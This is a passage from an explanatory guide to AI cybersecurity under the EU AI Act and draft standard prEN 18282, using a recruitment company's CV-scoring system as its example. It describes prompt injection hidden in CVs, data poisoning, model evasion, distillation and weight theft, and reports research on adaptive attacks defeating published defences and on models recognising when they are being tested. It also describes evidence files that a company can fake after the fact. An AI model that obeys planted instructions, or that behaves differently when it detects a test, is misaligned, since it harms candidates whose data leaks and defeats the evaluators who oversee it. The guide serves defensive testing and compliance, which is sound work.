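There is reason to doubt query limits however that dispute is settled. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. Banning accounts did little because new ones replaced them, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 at once. A rival would need far fewer accounts, about 4,000, to work within the recruitment company's upload limit.

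Anthropic had more success looking for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of variations on one prompt. It detected one campaign still in progress. CyberInsider lists further warning signs from the agencies' advisory, including new accounts that immediately reach their limits and consumer subscriptions with as much traffic as a company would generate. These methods suit large campaigns. Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare, and a campaign to collect 5,000 good answers could be even harder to distinguish from ordinary use.

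The agencies also advise providers to subtly degrade their answers to suspected distillers. The recruitment company shouldn't do this, because if it suspected the wrong account, it would be giving real applicants false scores. It can suspend the account and contact the customer instead.

Query limits can therefore make copying slower and more expensive, and they work best against someone with few accounts. Such limits may be enough for the recruitment company, since a rival has much less to gain from a CV classifier than from a leading language model.

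### Protecting the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights has a perfect copy without having to query the model. The thief can also test membership inference and evasion attacks on the copy in private. The company should encrypt the stored weights, limit which accounts can read them and keep old versions as secure as the live one.

The company can also cap the scoring server's outgoing traffic, because the weights are much larger than the scores. If the classifier has 400 million weights of two bytes each, the file is 800 megabytes, while ten thousand scores a day at 100 bytes each come to only 1 megabyte. With a cap of 10 megabytes a day, copying the whole file from the server would take 80 days, which gives staff time to notice. The cap has to apply outside the server, or an intruder could remove it.

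Prevention matters especially for confidentiality because the company can't undo a leak. It can fix the weakness and replace a system prompt within minutes, but it can't retrieve a candidate's CV or a copied classifier. The "Resolve" heading in clause 10.4 probably refers to fixing the weakness rather than recovering the lost information.

### What is a model flaw?

The AI Act does not define "model flaws", and neither do the public definitions in prEN 18282. The term is also the odd one out in Article 15(5), because the other four items are attacks or the means of attack, while a flaw is a property of the model. It has at least four possible readings:

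| Reading | Example | Measures | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any defect in the model | The classifier underrates nurses | Better data, accuracy tests | Almost complete overlap with accuracy and robustness |
| A learned weakness that an attacker can exploit | Very long CVs always score highly | Search for shortcuts, retrain, limit length | Partial overlap with accuracy, robustness and model evasion |
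| A fault in the algorithm or its code | A rare character makes the scoring program crash | Unusual test inputs, software fixes | Conventional cybersecurity |
| Any attack on a model that the Act does not name | A new way to manipulate the language model | Regular review of threats, limits on tools | Clause 10.6 on generative models |

Treating every defect as a model flaw fits the term's ordinary meaning, but it would extend a paragraph about attackers to every unintentional mistake and make the separate requirements on accuracy and robustness largely redundant. The catch-all reading would help keep the law up to date, but a provider can't plan specific measures against attacks that nobody has described.

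The draft's wording suggests that "model flaws" means exploitable weaknesses. In the introduction, CEN-CENELEC list "exploitation of model flaws" as a threat. Clause 11 has headings for testing against poisoning, adversarial attacks and confidentiality attacks, followed by "Model or algorithm exploitation testing", which is probably the counterpart to clause 10.5. The word "algorithm" suggests that some faults in the model's code also count. This is an inference from the headings, and the full text may say otherwise.

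The same flaw can affect both accuracy and cybersecurity. Suppose the classifier gives top scores to CVs longer than 20 pages, because most of the long CVs in its training data came from successful senior applicants. If only one honest applicant in 1,000 sends such a CV, the flaw barely affects average accuracy. But any candidate can add pages, so the error rate among honest applicants is almost useless for judging the security risk. To assess cybersecurity, the company should measure how easily someone can cause the error on purpose, in addition to the error frequency it measures for accuracy.

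The company can meet the five goals with simple steps. It can search for such shortcuts before release (prevent) and watch for a sudden rise in long CVs (detect). If candidates start using the trick, it can send long CVs to recruiters without a score (respond) and retrain the classifier with long but weak examples (resolve). A permanent limit on CV length would reduce the damage from similar tricks (control).

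Until the Commission or the final standard clarifies what "model flaw" means, the safest choice is to include any weakness in the model or its code that an outsider could exploit and that the other four classes do not clearly cover. The company can keep one list of defects and mark which legal requirements each affects, so it doesn't have to fix or document the same problem twice.

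## Testing the defences

The recruitment company has now chosen its measures, but it doesn't yet know whether they work. Clause 11 of prEN 18282 covers testing in about three pages, and only its headings are public. The headings list five kinds of testing: poisoning resistance, adversarial, confidentiality, "model or algorithm exploitation", and "composite and red-team". Other headings cover the life-cycle events that trigger a test and the acceptance criteria (the results that count as a pass).

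Adversarial testing is the only kind of testing with subheadings. From these, it seems that a provider must identify the attacks relevant to its system, design and run the tests, and state what it assumes the attacker knows. The poisoning and confidentiality tests depend equally on such assumptions, so the company should state them for every test. "Composite" testing probably means combining attacks, as when a rival copies the classifier and then practises attacks on the copy.

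An ordinary accuracy test can't replace any of these, because its data may contain no attacks. CEN-CENELEC use the AI Act's definition of testing data, which is data for confirming a system's expected performance, and a set of honest CVs can do that.

### What the attacker knows

Testers can play a white-box, grey-box or black-box attacker, as in NIST's taxonomy. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides black-box attackers into those who see the model's probabilities and those who see only its final answer. Candidates see even less if the classifier's scores are hidden, since they learn only whether they got an interview.

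Nasr and colleagues follow an old rule from cryptography, that a defence should hold even against someone who knows how it works. It makes sense for the recruitment company to follow it too, and not test only against what candidates can see today, because a former employee could describe the filters and a recruiter could extract the system prompt.

The company can give its testers the classifier's weights, but it doesn't have the weights of its supplier's language model. The best it can do there is a grey-box test, in which testers know the prompts, tools and checks but can only query the model. Not having the weights may reduce the test's realism less than expected. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks calculated from a language model's weights are still unreliable, and they generally recommend methods that work directly on the text.

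### Why tests need adaptive attacks

A static test uses a fixed list of known attacks, while in an adaptive test the attacker keeps changing the attack until it works or the budget runs out.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For one defence, the attack success rate rose from 2% on a static benchmark to 96% under adaptive attack. The researchers also held a red-teaming competition in which more than 500 people played the attacker. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded in every one, while an automated search succeeded in 69%.

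All 12 defences relied on a model to resist or recognise an attack. The redesigned recruitment agent relies mainly on ordinary software that limits what the model can do, and there is much less evidence on how such designs withstand adaptive attacks. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested one such design in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. The design cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%. These results are encouraging but far from conclusive, because the researchers used a small, weak model and a single handwritten attack template.

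By late 2026, the newest models resisted nearly all the old static attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this meant the problem was solved, testing seven models on 100 simulated tasks with a group of cooperating AI agents as the attacker. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted every attack when older Gemini models ran the agents. When Gemini 4 Argon itself ran them, it resisted in 87% of scenarios with up to 150 queries and in 66% with the full budget of 320. None of the other six models resisted in more than 10% of scenarios at the full budget.

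The researchers switched off Gemini's external defences, and the attacks only tried to trigger harmless, irrelevant actions. The percentages therefore don't predict how often a real product would leak data.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an even larger jump. On the same 40 coding scenarios, the share of successful attempts against another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, rose from 2.68% to 90.93% when the security firm Gray Swan used a stronger attacker. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios. Real attackers can seldom do this. A candidate, for example, never sees the recruiter's summary, though they may be able to rehearse on the supplier's public model. An adaptive test therefore shows the company something close to the worst case.

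Some comparisons exaggerate the gap between static and adaptive results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences that let through few static attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. But the static tests covered 420 cases and the adaptive tests only 40, which the researchers had selected as vulnerable.

### What a clean result proves

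Suppose testers try 300 attacks and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300 this gives 0.99%. A simple approximation is 3 ÷ n. So after 300 attempts without a success, the true success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, 100 attempts have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% chance of at least one success.

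| Success rate per try to rule out | Clean tries needed | Chance of a success in 50 tries at that rate | Chance in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 299 | 39% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 0.5% | 1% |

A pass mark of "under 1%" allows a 39% chance of at least one success in a hiring campaign with 50 attempts. If the company wants that chance to be at most 5%, it needs a success rate of about 0.1% per attempt. Showing this takes 2,921 test attempts without a success, or roughly 58 for every real attack it expects. The company should therefore state whether the pass mark applies per attempt or per campaign, and how many attempts a campaign includes.

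Small tests can also fail good systems. A system with a true attack success rate of 0.1% still has a 26% chance of failing a test that requires 300 tries without a successful attack. The company could instead allow one success in 473 tries or two in 628, either of which also shows a rate below 1%, but it has to choose before the test starts. If it repeats a failed 300-try test without changing anything, a system with a true rate of 1% has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tests.

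These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which is rarely true of attacks on models. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen and faced 200 attack attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Only 2 of the 2,800 attempts (0.07%) succeeded, but they were in different scenarios, so 200 attempts were enough to break one scenario in seven.

Repeated attempts can also succeed less often than the formula for independent attempts predicts. Narisetty and colleagues cite results for the older Claude Opus 4.5, in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The results are lower probably because some scenarios are easy to break and others almost impossible.

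The recruitment company would therefore learn far more from testing 300 different instructions in 300 different CVs than from repeating one instruction 300 times. The number of scenarios also matters. Anthropic saw no successful attack on Fable 5.1 in 110 browser scenarios with the model's strongest safeguards on. Even if those scenarios were a random sample, up to 2.7% of similar ones could be vulnerable.

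Very large tests with no failures need the same caution. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a filter on the model's output leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. If the attacks had been independent, the filter's result would rule out a leak rate above 0.02%, or one in 5,000. They were not, because an automated attacker developed them from earlier ones. A different attacker might also do better.

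### Fixed or risk-based pass marks

CEN-CENELEC promise "objective criteria" in the scope of the draft, and the simplest criterion would be a fixed limit. The standard could require, for example, that no more than 1% of hidden instructions succeed in any high-risk system. A small provider would know its target from the start, customers could compare products, and a company couldn't relax the limit after a bad result.

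However, whether a model meets a fixed limit can depend on changes to the test. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that an attacker had a 2.0% chance of beating Opus 5 within 15 attempts on a benchmark of indirect prompt injection. In September it reported 4.8% for the same model, after the benchmark had gained new scenarios and attacks and the tests had begun to include older models that take over some requests. Under a limit of 3%, Opus 5 would have passed in July and failed in September. A single limit also counts a flattering summary the same as a leaked file, though the company's directors tolerate only the flattering summary.

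A risk-based limit avoids this second problem, because the company derives it from the harm and the expected number of attempts. It also fits Article 15(5), which requires solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. However, a company that measures 4% may decide afterwards that 5% was acceptable.

The draft could reasonably fix the procedure and let the number depend on the risk. Before testing, a provider would have to write down the harm, the attacker's knowledge and budget, the expected number of attempts, the confidence level and the tolerated chance of success. Two testers with the same results would then reach the same verdict, which is a fair meaning of "objective". Clause 11.9 is long enough to contain such a rule, but it is not publicly known whether it does.

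### A test plan for the recruitment system

The numbers in this plan are invented for the example and do not come from the draft.

| Test | Attacker knowledge | Sample size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning: add fake CVs with a shared rare phrase to a copy of the training data, then retrain | Grey-box: knows the base model, filters and upload caps, but can't set labels | 59 retrained classifiers, each with as many fakes as the caps allow | The phrase moves the average score by less than 5 points in all 59 |
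| Adversarial: reword unsuitable CVs | White-box: can practise on the classifier without limit | 300 CVs | At most 8 score above 60 |
| Adversarial: hide instructions that ask for a flattering summary | Grey-box: knows the prompts and checks, but can only query the language model | 300 CVs, each with a different instruction | At most 1 misleading summary |
| Confidentiality: membership inference | White-box | 1,000 CVs from the training data and 1,000 others | The attack identifies at most 20 training CVs while wrongly flagging 10 others |
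| Exploitation: upload very long or malformed CVs | White-box | 3,000 files | No crash, and no score more than 20 points above the original CV's |
| Composite: send e-mail requests from a model that obeys every hidden instruction | White-box for the company's own software | 3,000 requests, covering every data source and type of recipient | No candidate's file leaves the employer |
| Red team: combine any attacks | Full design documents, a candidate account and a recruiter account | Five outside specialists for two weeks | No outcome that the directors have ruled out; the company fixes every other finding or a named manager accepts it |

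If retraining a classifier takes an hour, retraining 59 takes about two and a half days. If the attack fails in all 59 runs, the test shows with 95% confidence that it works in fewer than 5% of training runs. At the same confidence level, eight successes in 300 rewordings also show a rate below 5%. One misleading summary in 300 shows a rate below 2%, or on average less than one success per campaign of 50 attempts.

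For the e-mail test, the company replaces the language model with a simple program that always makes the malicious request, much as Zhou and colleagues forced their agent to obey planted instructions. The test takes almost no resources to run and doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker is. Ordinary software usually treats the same request the same way every time, so coverage matters more than the success rate, and a single leaked file should stop the release.

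The red team's purpose is to find attacks that nobody put in the plan. Its result isn't a success rate, because two weeks of work by five people amounts to one attempt at the whole system. Nasr and colleagues advise giving human attackers the details of every defence. The red team should also have strong automated tools, since Kurakin and colleagues note that attacks recorded in a public competition for human attackers now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

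### What can invalidate a result

Developers can tune their defences to a static test set without meaning to. If they adjust a filter until it blocks all 300 hidden instructions in the set, the next run shows only that the filter blocks those 300. The testers should keep their attacks secret from the developers and write new ones for each major release.

Testing the model without its tools is another common mistake. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment never succeeded, even after 200 attempts. When the model worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th. A supplier's published score for one setting is therefore a poor guide to how well a product that reads CVs and sends e-mail will resist attack.

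A test of the right product can still use the wrong settings. Gray Swan discovered that some of its earlier tests of Claude models "without thinking" had left thinking on. In its coding test with the stronger attacker, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 was answered by an older model, which takes over when a safety classifier blocks the newer one. The recruitment company should record which model answered each request and with what settings.

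An automated judge, usually another language model that decides whether each attack worked, can make mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human verdicts on 596 answers and found that three general-purpose models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. If a judge finds no successful attacks in 300 tries, the true success rate could be as high as about 1% with a perfect judge, 1.5% with one that catches 65% of successes, and 17% with one that catches 6%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges performed close to chance when the attacks or the tested models changed, so testers need to recheck a judge after either changes.

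The e-mail test avoids this problem because a program can check whether a message left the system. A person has to judge whether a summary is misleading, and a recruiter spending two minutes on each could read all 300 summaries in ten hours.

Models may also recognise that they are in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Their scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each closed developer did best. This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they behave differently as a result.

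Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on experiments with 37 open models, warns that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

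The company can at least avoid obvious clues that it is running a test, such as a CV from "Test Candidate 14" with an address at example.com. Testers should use realistic CVs and the live system prompt, on a copy of the system that can't send real e-mail.

### When to test again

If a company updates its product's model after the test, the result applies to a version it no longer sells. Newer models aren't always safer in every respect. In Gray Swan's coding tests without extra safeguards, switching from Opus 5 to the newer Fable 5.1 would have raised the weaker attacker's success rate from 2.68% to 9.26%, mostly because of the older model behind Fable 5.1. It would have lowered the stronger attacker's rate from 90.93% to 56.87%.

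The text of clause 11.2, on life-cycle triggers, isn't public, so the recruitment company could start with its own list:

| Event | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| The supplier changes the language model | Hidden instructions, red team |
| The company fine-tunes the classifier again | Poisoning, rewording, membership inference, exploitation |
| A developer changes the system prompt or a filter | Hidden instructions |
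| The system gains a tool, a data source or new access rights | E-mail requests, extended to the new access; red team |
| A developer changes the orchestrator or the e-mail checks | E-mail requests |
| An incident or published attack reveals a gap in the tests | The affected tests, with the new attack added |
| Six months pass without any of these | Rewording and hidden instructions, with the strongest attacker available |

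The six-month rule is there because attackers can improve while the system stays the same, as the tests on Gemini 4 Argon showed.

Running every test after each small edit would be too expensive, but the e-mail test can run automatically before every release. After a change to the prompt, a quick test with 59 hidden instructions has a 95% chance of revealing a problem if the attacks' success rate has risen to 5%. It would probably miss a rise from 0.1% to 1%, so the company still needs the full test before a major release.

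The supplier's model is the hardest part to control, because it can change without the company doing anything. If the supplier retires the tested version at short notice, the company should be ready to switch off summaries until the new version passes its tests. Recruiters can read the CVs themselves in the meantime.

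## Monitoring, incident response and the evidence file

A test result describes the recruitment system only on the day of the test, so after release the company has to notice new attacks, limit the damage from those that succeed, and keep records that an outsider can check. prEN 18282 has no separate clause on monitoring, but it includes "detect" and "respond" under each of the five classes of attack. Its last clause, Clause 12, covers documentation.

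### What to log

Article 12 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. The recruitment company deletes its log of prompts and replies after 90 days, so it needs a log that lasts longer.

A separate CEN draft standard, prEN 18229-1 (*AI trustworthiness framework*), covers how to do this. It went out for comment on 28 May 2026, with publication planned for 30 May 2027. The events it lists include changes in accuracy, security status and data quality. An expected event that does not happen also counts, so if the nightly check of the classifier's hash fails to run, the company should log that.

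CEN also expects the logs to show whether the system was working in the same way as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. For each score, the company could record the time, the CV's identifier and hash, and the classifier version. For each prompt, it could record the versions of the system prompt and language model, the documents retrieved, any action requested and the result of every check.

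If a harm is irreversible, the draft requires the provider to keep logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause. Six months is too short for data poisoning. A fake CV uploaded one January may enter the training data the next January and distort scores for another year, so the company should keep upload records for at least two years.

### Signals of each attack

| Attack | Signal to look for | What it can miss |
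|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Groups of uploads that share a rare phrase | Fakes spread over many accounts and months |
| Model poisoning | A changed file hash; large differences between old and new classifiers on the same CV | A backdoor whose trigger nobody has used yet |
| Model evasion | Repeated uploads of slightly different CVs; high scores that recruiters keep overruling | One upload by someone who practised on a copy |
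| Confidentiality attacks | Near-identical queries from accounts that share payment details | A small, slow campaign |
| Model flaws | Crashes; scores that rise with something irrelevant, such as length | Flaws that few inputs trigger |
| Prompt injection | Blocked e-mails; a reading call that returns text instead of a number | A flattering summary |

A blocked e-mail is the clearest of these signals, because the software applies a definite rule. Most of the others need human judgement. Suppose a campaign places 50 hostile CVs among 9,950 honest ones, and a detector catches 80% of the hostile CVs but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. Staff would get 40 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so they should start with alarms that involve an attempted action.

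### What drift can and cannot show

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or results. The company can look for it by also running its weekly test CVs through the classifier and comparing the results with live scores. If the test scores change, somebody has changed the classifier or the software around it. If only the live scores change, the mix of applicants has probably changed. The reason may be innocent, such as a large hospital starting to hire nurses through the system.

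Monitoring the average score is a poor way to detect a few attackers. If 50 of 10,000 candidates each raise their score by 40 points, the average rises by only 0.2 points. With a typical spread of 20 points between candidates, chance alone moves the average by about 0.2 points from one campaign to the next.

The top of the range is more informative. If 1% of candidates normally score above 90, the company expects 100 such scores, give or take 10. Fifty more would stand out. But the chart would not show whether the extra candidates were cheating or unusually good, so a recruiter would have to read their CVs.

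### The privacy cost of logging

The prompt log contains the text of CVs, so an application can stay there after the candidate has withdrawn it. An employer might also use the log to monitor staff, because it can show how long each recruiter spends on a CV.

The company could keep two logs. The long-lived one would contain identifiers, hashes, versions and check results, but no CV text. The other would hold full prompts and replies for 30 days, with access only for investigations. Identifiers that the company can link to people are still personal data, so the first log needs protection too.

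This means that three months after an attack, investigators might know which CV caused a blocked e-mail but be unable to read the CV. Keeping the full text of a random 1% of prompts would not help much, because there is a 61% chance that the sample would include none of 50 hostile CVs. The company would do better to keep the full text whenever an alarm goes off.

### From first alarm to return to service

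Suppose that at 9:00 on a Tuesday the e-mail service blocks a message that would have sent a candidate's file to an unknown address. An engineer searches the log and finds that three similar messages left another employer's account on Monday evening. A faulty release had let text from a CV create e-mail drafts, a wrong setting had switched off that employer's recipient check, and a recruiter had approved the messages without reading them. The company could respond as follows:

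1. Contain the attack. The engineer switches off the e-mail tool for all employers and hides the hostile applications from searches. The engineer must have the authority to do this without waiting for a manager.
2. Preserve the evidence. Before repairing anything, staff copy the applications, logs, settings and software, and pause automatic deletion. They save the model's original replies, because the model may answer differently if they run it again. They also ask its supplier to keep its own records.
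3. Find the extent. Staff search for every prompt that included the hostile applications and every e-mail sent since the faulty release.
4. Roll back. The company restores the previous release and removes the hostile applications from the live system and the training data. The classifier can stay in use if it was trained before the applications arrived.
5. Notify the people and authorities entitled to know.
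6. Retest. Testers add this attack to the e-mail test, run it again and check the recipient setting at every employer.
7. Return to service. A named manager approves the restart, first for one employer and then for the rest.

The order of the first four steps also matters legally. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Switching off a tool is unlikely to affect that evaluation, but deleting the only copy of a hostile CV could.

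### Reporting duties and deadlines

Three EU laws could apply to this incident. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the leaked files. The Cyber Resilience Act covers security problems in products, and the AI Act covers serious incidents caused by high-risk systems.

| Duty | In force? | Report goes to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: personal data breach that is likely to put people at risk | Yes | Data protection authority | 72 hours |
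| Cyber Resilience Act: actively exploited vulnerability | Since 11 September 2026 | National incident response team and ENISA | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available |
| Cyber Resilience Act: severe incident | Since 11 September 2026 | National incident response team and ENISA | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report one month later |
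| AI Act: serious incident | In practice, from 2 December 2027 for listed uses | Market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |

Under the GDPR, whoever decides how the data is used must notify the authority. For live applications, that is probably the employer, and the recruitment company must tell the employer without undue delay.

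ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the Cyber Resilience Act deadlines, which start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Commission's July 2026 guidance interprets "becoming aware" in line with GDPR guidance. Under the GDPR guidance, an organisation is aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. In the example, the manufacturer probably becomes aware when the engineer finds the three sent messages, not when the first alarm goes off.

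Addleshaw Goddard explain that the Commission's guidance excludes most services people use only through a web browser. The recruitment company would therefore probably have no duty to report under the Cyber Resilience Act today, but it would probably have one if it added a phone app or browser extension. Freshfields note that manufacturers must also inform affected users.

A covered company should register on ENISA's reporting platform before it has anything to report. Markovic (2026) explains in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that staff have to enter each notification by hand, and that a report sent to the wrong country's team may be invalid.

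Article 73 of the AI Act, which requires serious incidents to be reported, formally took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the reporting duty probably has no practical effect until those rules apply. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's summary of the Commission's draft guidance gives privacy violations as an example, so the leak would probably count as a serious incident.

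The draft reporting form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), has separate fields for the dates when the incident happened, when someone detected it and when the company realised it had to report it. The company should record each date at the time, because the dates will be hard to reconstruct two weeks later.

### Reporting a model weakness

The draft CEN-CENELEC standard prEN 40000-1-3 covers vulnerability handling under the Cyber Resilience Act. Under it, a manufacturer receives a report, verifies it, develops and tests a fix, releases an update and monitors the result. This process suits an ordinary bug, which usually appears every time someone repeats the same steps and disappears when a developer corrects the code.

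A weakness in a model may appear only some of the time. If a hidden instruction works on 2% of attempts, someone who tries it 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing it fail every time and may wrongly close the report. They would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A useful report therefore includes the number of attempts and successes, the exact model version, the settings, the system prompt and the documents the model read.

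The company often cannot fix a weakness in the model. It can restrict a tool or add a filter, then record how far the attack's success rate fell, but it shouldn't mark the weakness as "fixed". It should also tell the model's supplier, since other products built on the same model may have the same weakness.

The draft lets a manufacturer delay publishing details of a fixed vulnerability until users have been able to install the update. Publication is harder to time for a model weakness, which may never have such an update. Publishing the exact wording of an attack would also help others use it, so the company could instead publish the type of attack, the affected versions and the precautions employers should take.

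It is also unclear when a model weakness becomes reportable. The Cyber Resilience Act's definition, quoted in *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026), requires "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has abused the vulnerability in a system without the owner's permission. If a job candidate successfully hides an instruction in a CV, that arguably meets this test. Read literally, the definition could require a covered manufacturer to report a known weakness of all language models, so the company should decide in advance how it will treat such cases and record why.

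### Clause 12 as an evidence file

Clause 12 takes up about three pages, and only its headings are public. In order, they cover general requirements, circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, technical measures and testing, and instructions for use. Technical measures and testing share a heading, which suggests that a provider should record each measure with evidence that it works.

The evidence file is most useful if a reader can follow one threat all the way through it. The table uses invented entries to trace the threat in which a stranger plants an instruction to e-mail other candidates' files.

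| Part of the file | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances (12.2) | Anyone can upload a CV, and the language model reads stored CVs for recruiters who can send e-mail | Dated data-flow diagram and asset inventory |
| Vulnerabilities (12.3) | V4: the language model may obey instructions in documents | Results of tests with hidden instructions |
| Threats (12.4) | T2: a stranger uses V4 to have other candidates' files sent out | Threat list, with the analysts' names and the date |
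| Risks (12.5) | T2 could expose personal data; the directors do not accept this outcome | Signed decision and the reasons for it |
| Measures and testing (12.6) | M7: reading calls have no tools. M8: the e-mail service blocks candidates' files from leaving the employer. M9: a recruiter approves each message with an attachment | 3,000 forced requests with no file sent out; software version; red-team report |
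| Instructions for use (12.7) | Employers must keep the list of permitted recipients current and report unexpected drafts | The manual, with its version and release date |

The references should work in both directions. If a developer wants to remove M8 because it slows down the e-mail service, the file should show that T2 depends on it.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the instructions for use to include the level of cybersecurity the provider has tested and the circumstances that could affect it. The company can give employers its test results and the system's known limits without including working attacks. The full file should stay confidential, like the threat model it contains.

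The same file will form part of the technical documentation for the AI Act, which providers must keep for ten years. The documentation must also include a plan for monitoring the system after release. The European Parliament and Council have given the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for this plan, three months before the rules for recruitment systems apply. Small and medium-sized companies will be able to use a simplified form for the documentation.

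The company can start on the organisational work sooner. The contents list of *prEN 18286*, the draft of the quality management standard that the Commission has since cited, includes post-market monitoring, reporting serious incidents and managing suppliers.

### Who checks the file

For recruitment and most other listed uses, providers check their own systems. The provider examines its quality management and technical documentation, signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. No outsider has to see the file before launch, although a market surveillance authority can ask for it later.

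A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. It can be needed in two main situations:

- Providers of listed biometric systems can assess themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards, or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are lacking). Otherwise they need a notified body.
- AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, follows the assessment procedure for the product. If that procedure lets manufacturers avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards, they can do so only if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

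A delay to prEN 18282 could therefore send more providers of biometric systems and regulated products to notified bodies. The recruitment company would still assess itself, but without the presumption of conformity.

A system already on sale before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The recruitment company shouldn't rely on this exemption for long, because replacing the language model or adding a tool could well count as a significant change.

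A substantial modification after the first assessment requires a new assessment. The definition excludes changes that the provider planned in the original assessment, so the company should describe its annual fine-tuning in the file, with limits on how much the classifier may change.

### What an assessor should ask

An assessor, whether from a notified body or another team in the company, learns more by following a few examples closely than by checking that every heading has text under it. Useful requests include:

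- Choose a tool from the live settings and show where the file covers it.
- Choose a threat and show the test of each measure against it. Did the testers use the version now on sale?
- Show a test that failed, and what the company changed as a result.
- Name the risks that the company accepted and the person who accepted them. What would change that person's mind?
- Use the logs to explain a score from five months ago.
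- Switch off the e-mail tool on a test copy. How long did it take?

An evidence file written after the fact often looks tidier than one kept during development. Every document dates from the week before launch, every threat has exactly one measure, and no test has failed. A risk decision may mention a tool that did not exist at the time. Engineers may be unable to explain measures they supposedly chose.

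A language model can write a convincing evidence file in an afternoon, so polished text is poor evidence. Raw test results, code history and old versions of diagrams are harder to fake consistently. Late documentation isn't always dishonest, because a company with an older system may have to reconstruct its reasoning. It should put the real date on the document and mark what it no longer knows.

### Building on another company's model

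The recruitment company is responsible for its whole system, including a language model whose training it cannot inspect. The company should record this limit in the evidence file and explain which measures work despite it, such as giving the model no access to tools when it reads CVs. Under Principle 3 of prEN 18282, the company could justify these measures as alternatives to inspecting the model.

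The AI Act also places duties on suppliers. Providers of general-purpose models must tell companies that build on them about the models' capabilities and limitations. Article 25(4) also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, covering the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Under a change made by the European Parliament and Council, breaches of this duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

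Besides a fixed model version and notice of changes, the company should ask for a list of known failures, permission to run attack tests and prompt notice of security incidents. A supplier of one of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but the company might learn of them from the news unless the supplier has agreed to notify it. A small customer may have to accept the supplier's standard terms. If those terms leave out something essential, the company should choose another supplier or give the model a smaller role.

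Article 25(4) exempts open-source components from the requirement for a written agreement, but not general-purpose AI models. If the free base model behind the classifier is general-purpose, the company appears to need a written agreement with its publisher, who may never reply. A smaller model built only to classify text would probably avoid this problem, and the company could test it more thoroughly.

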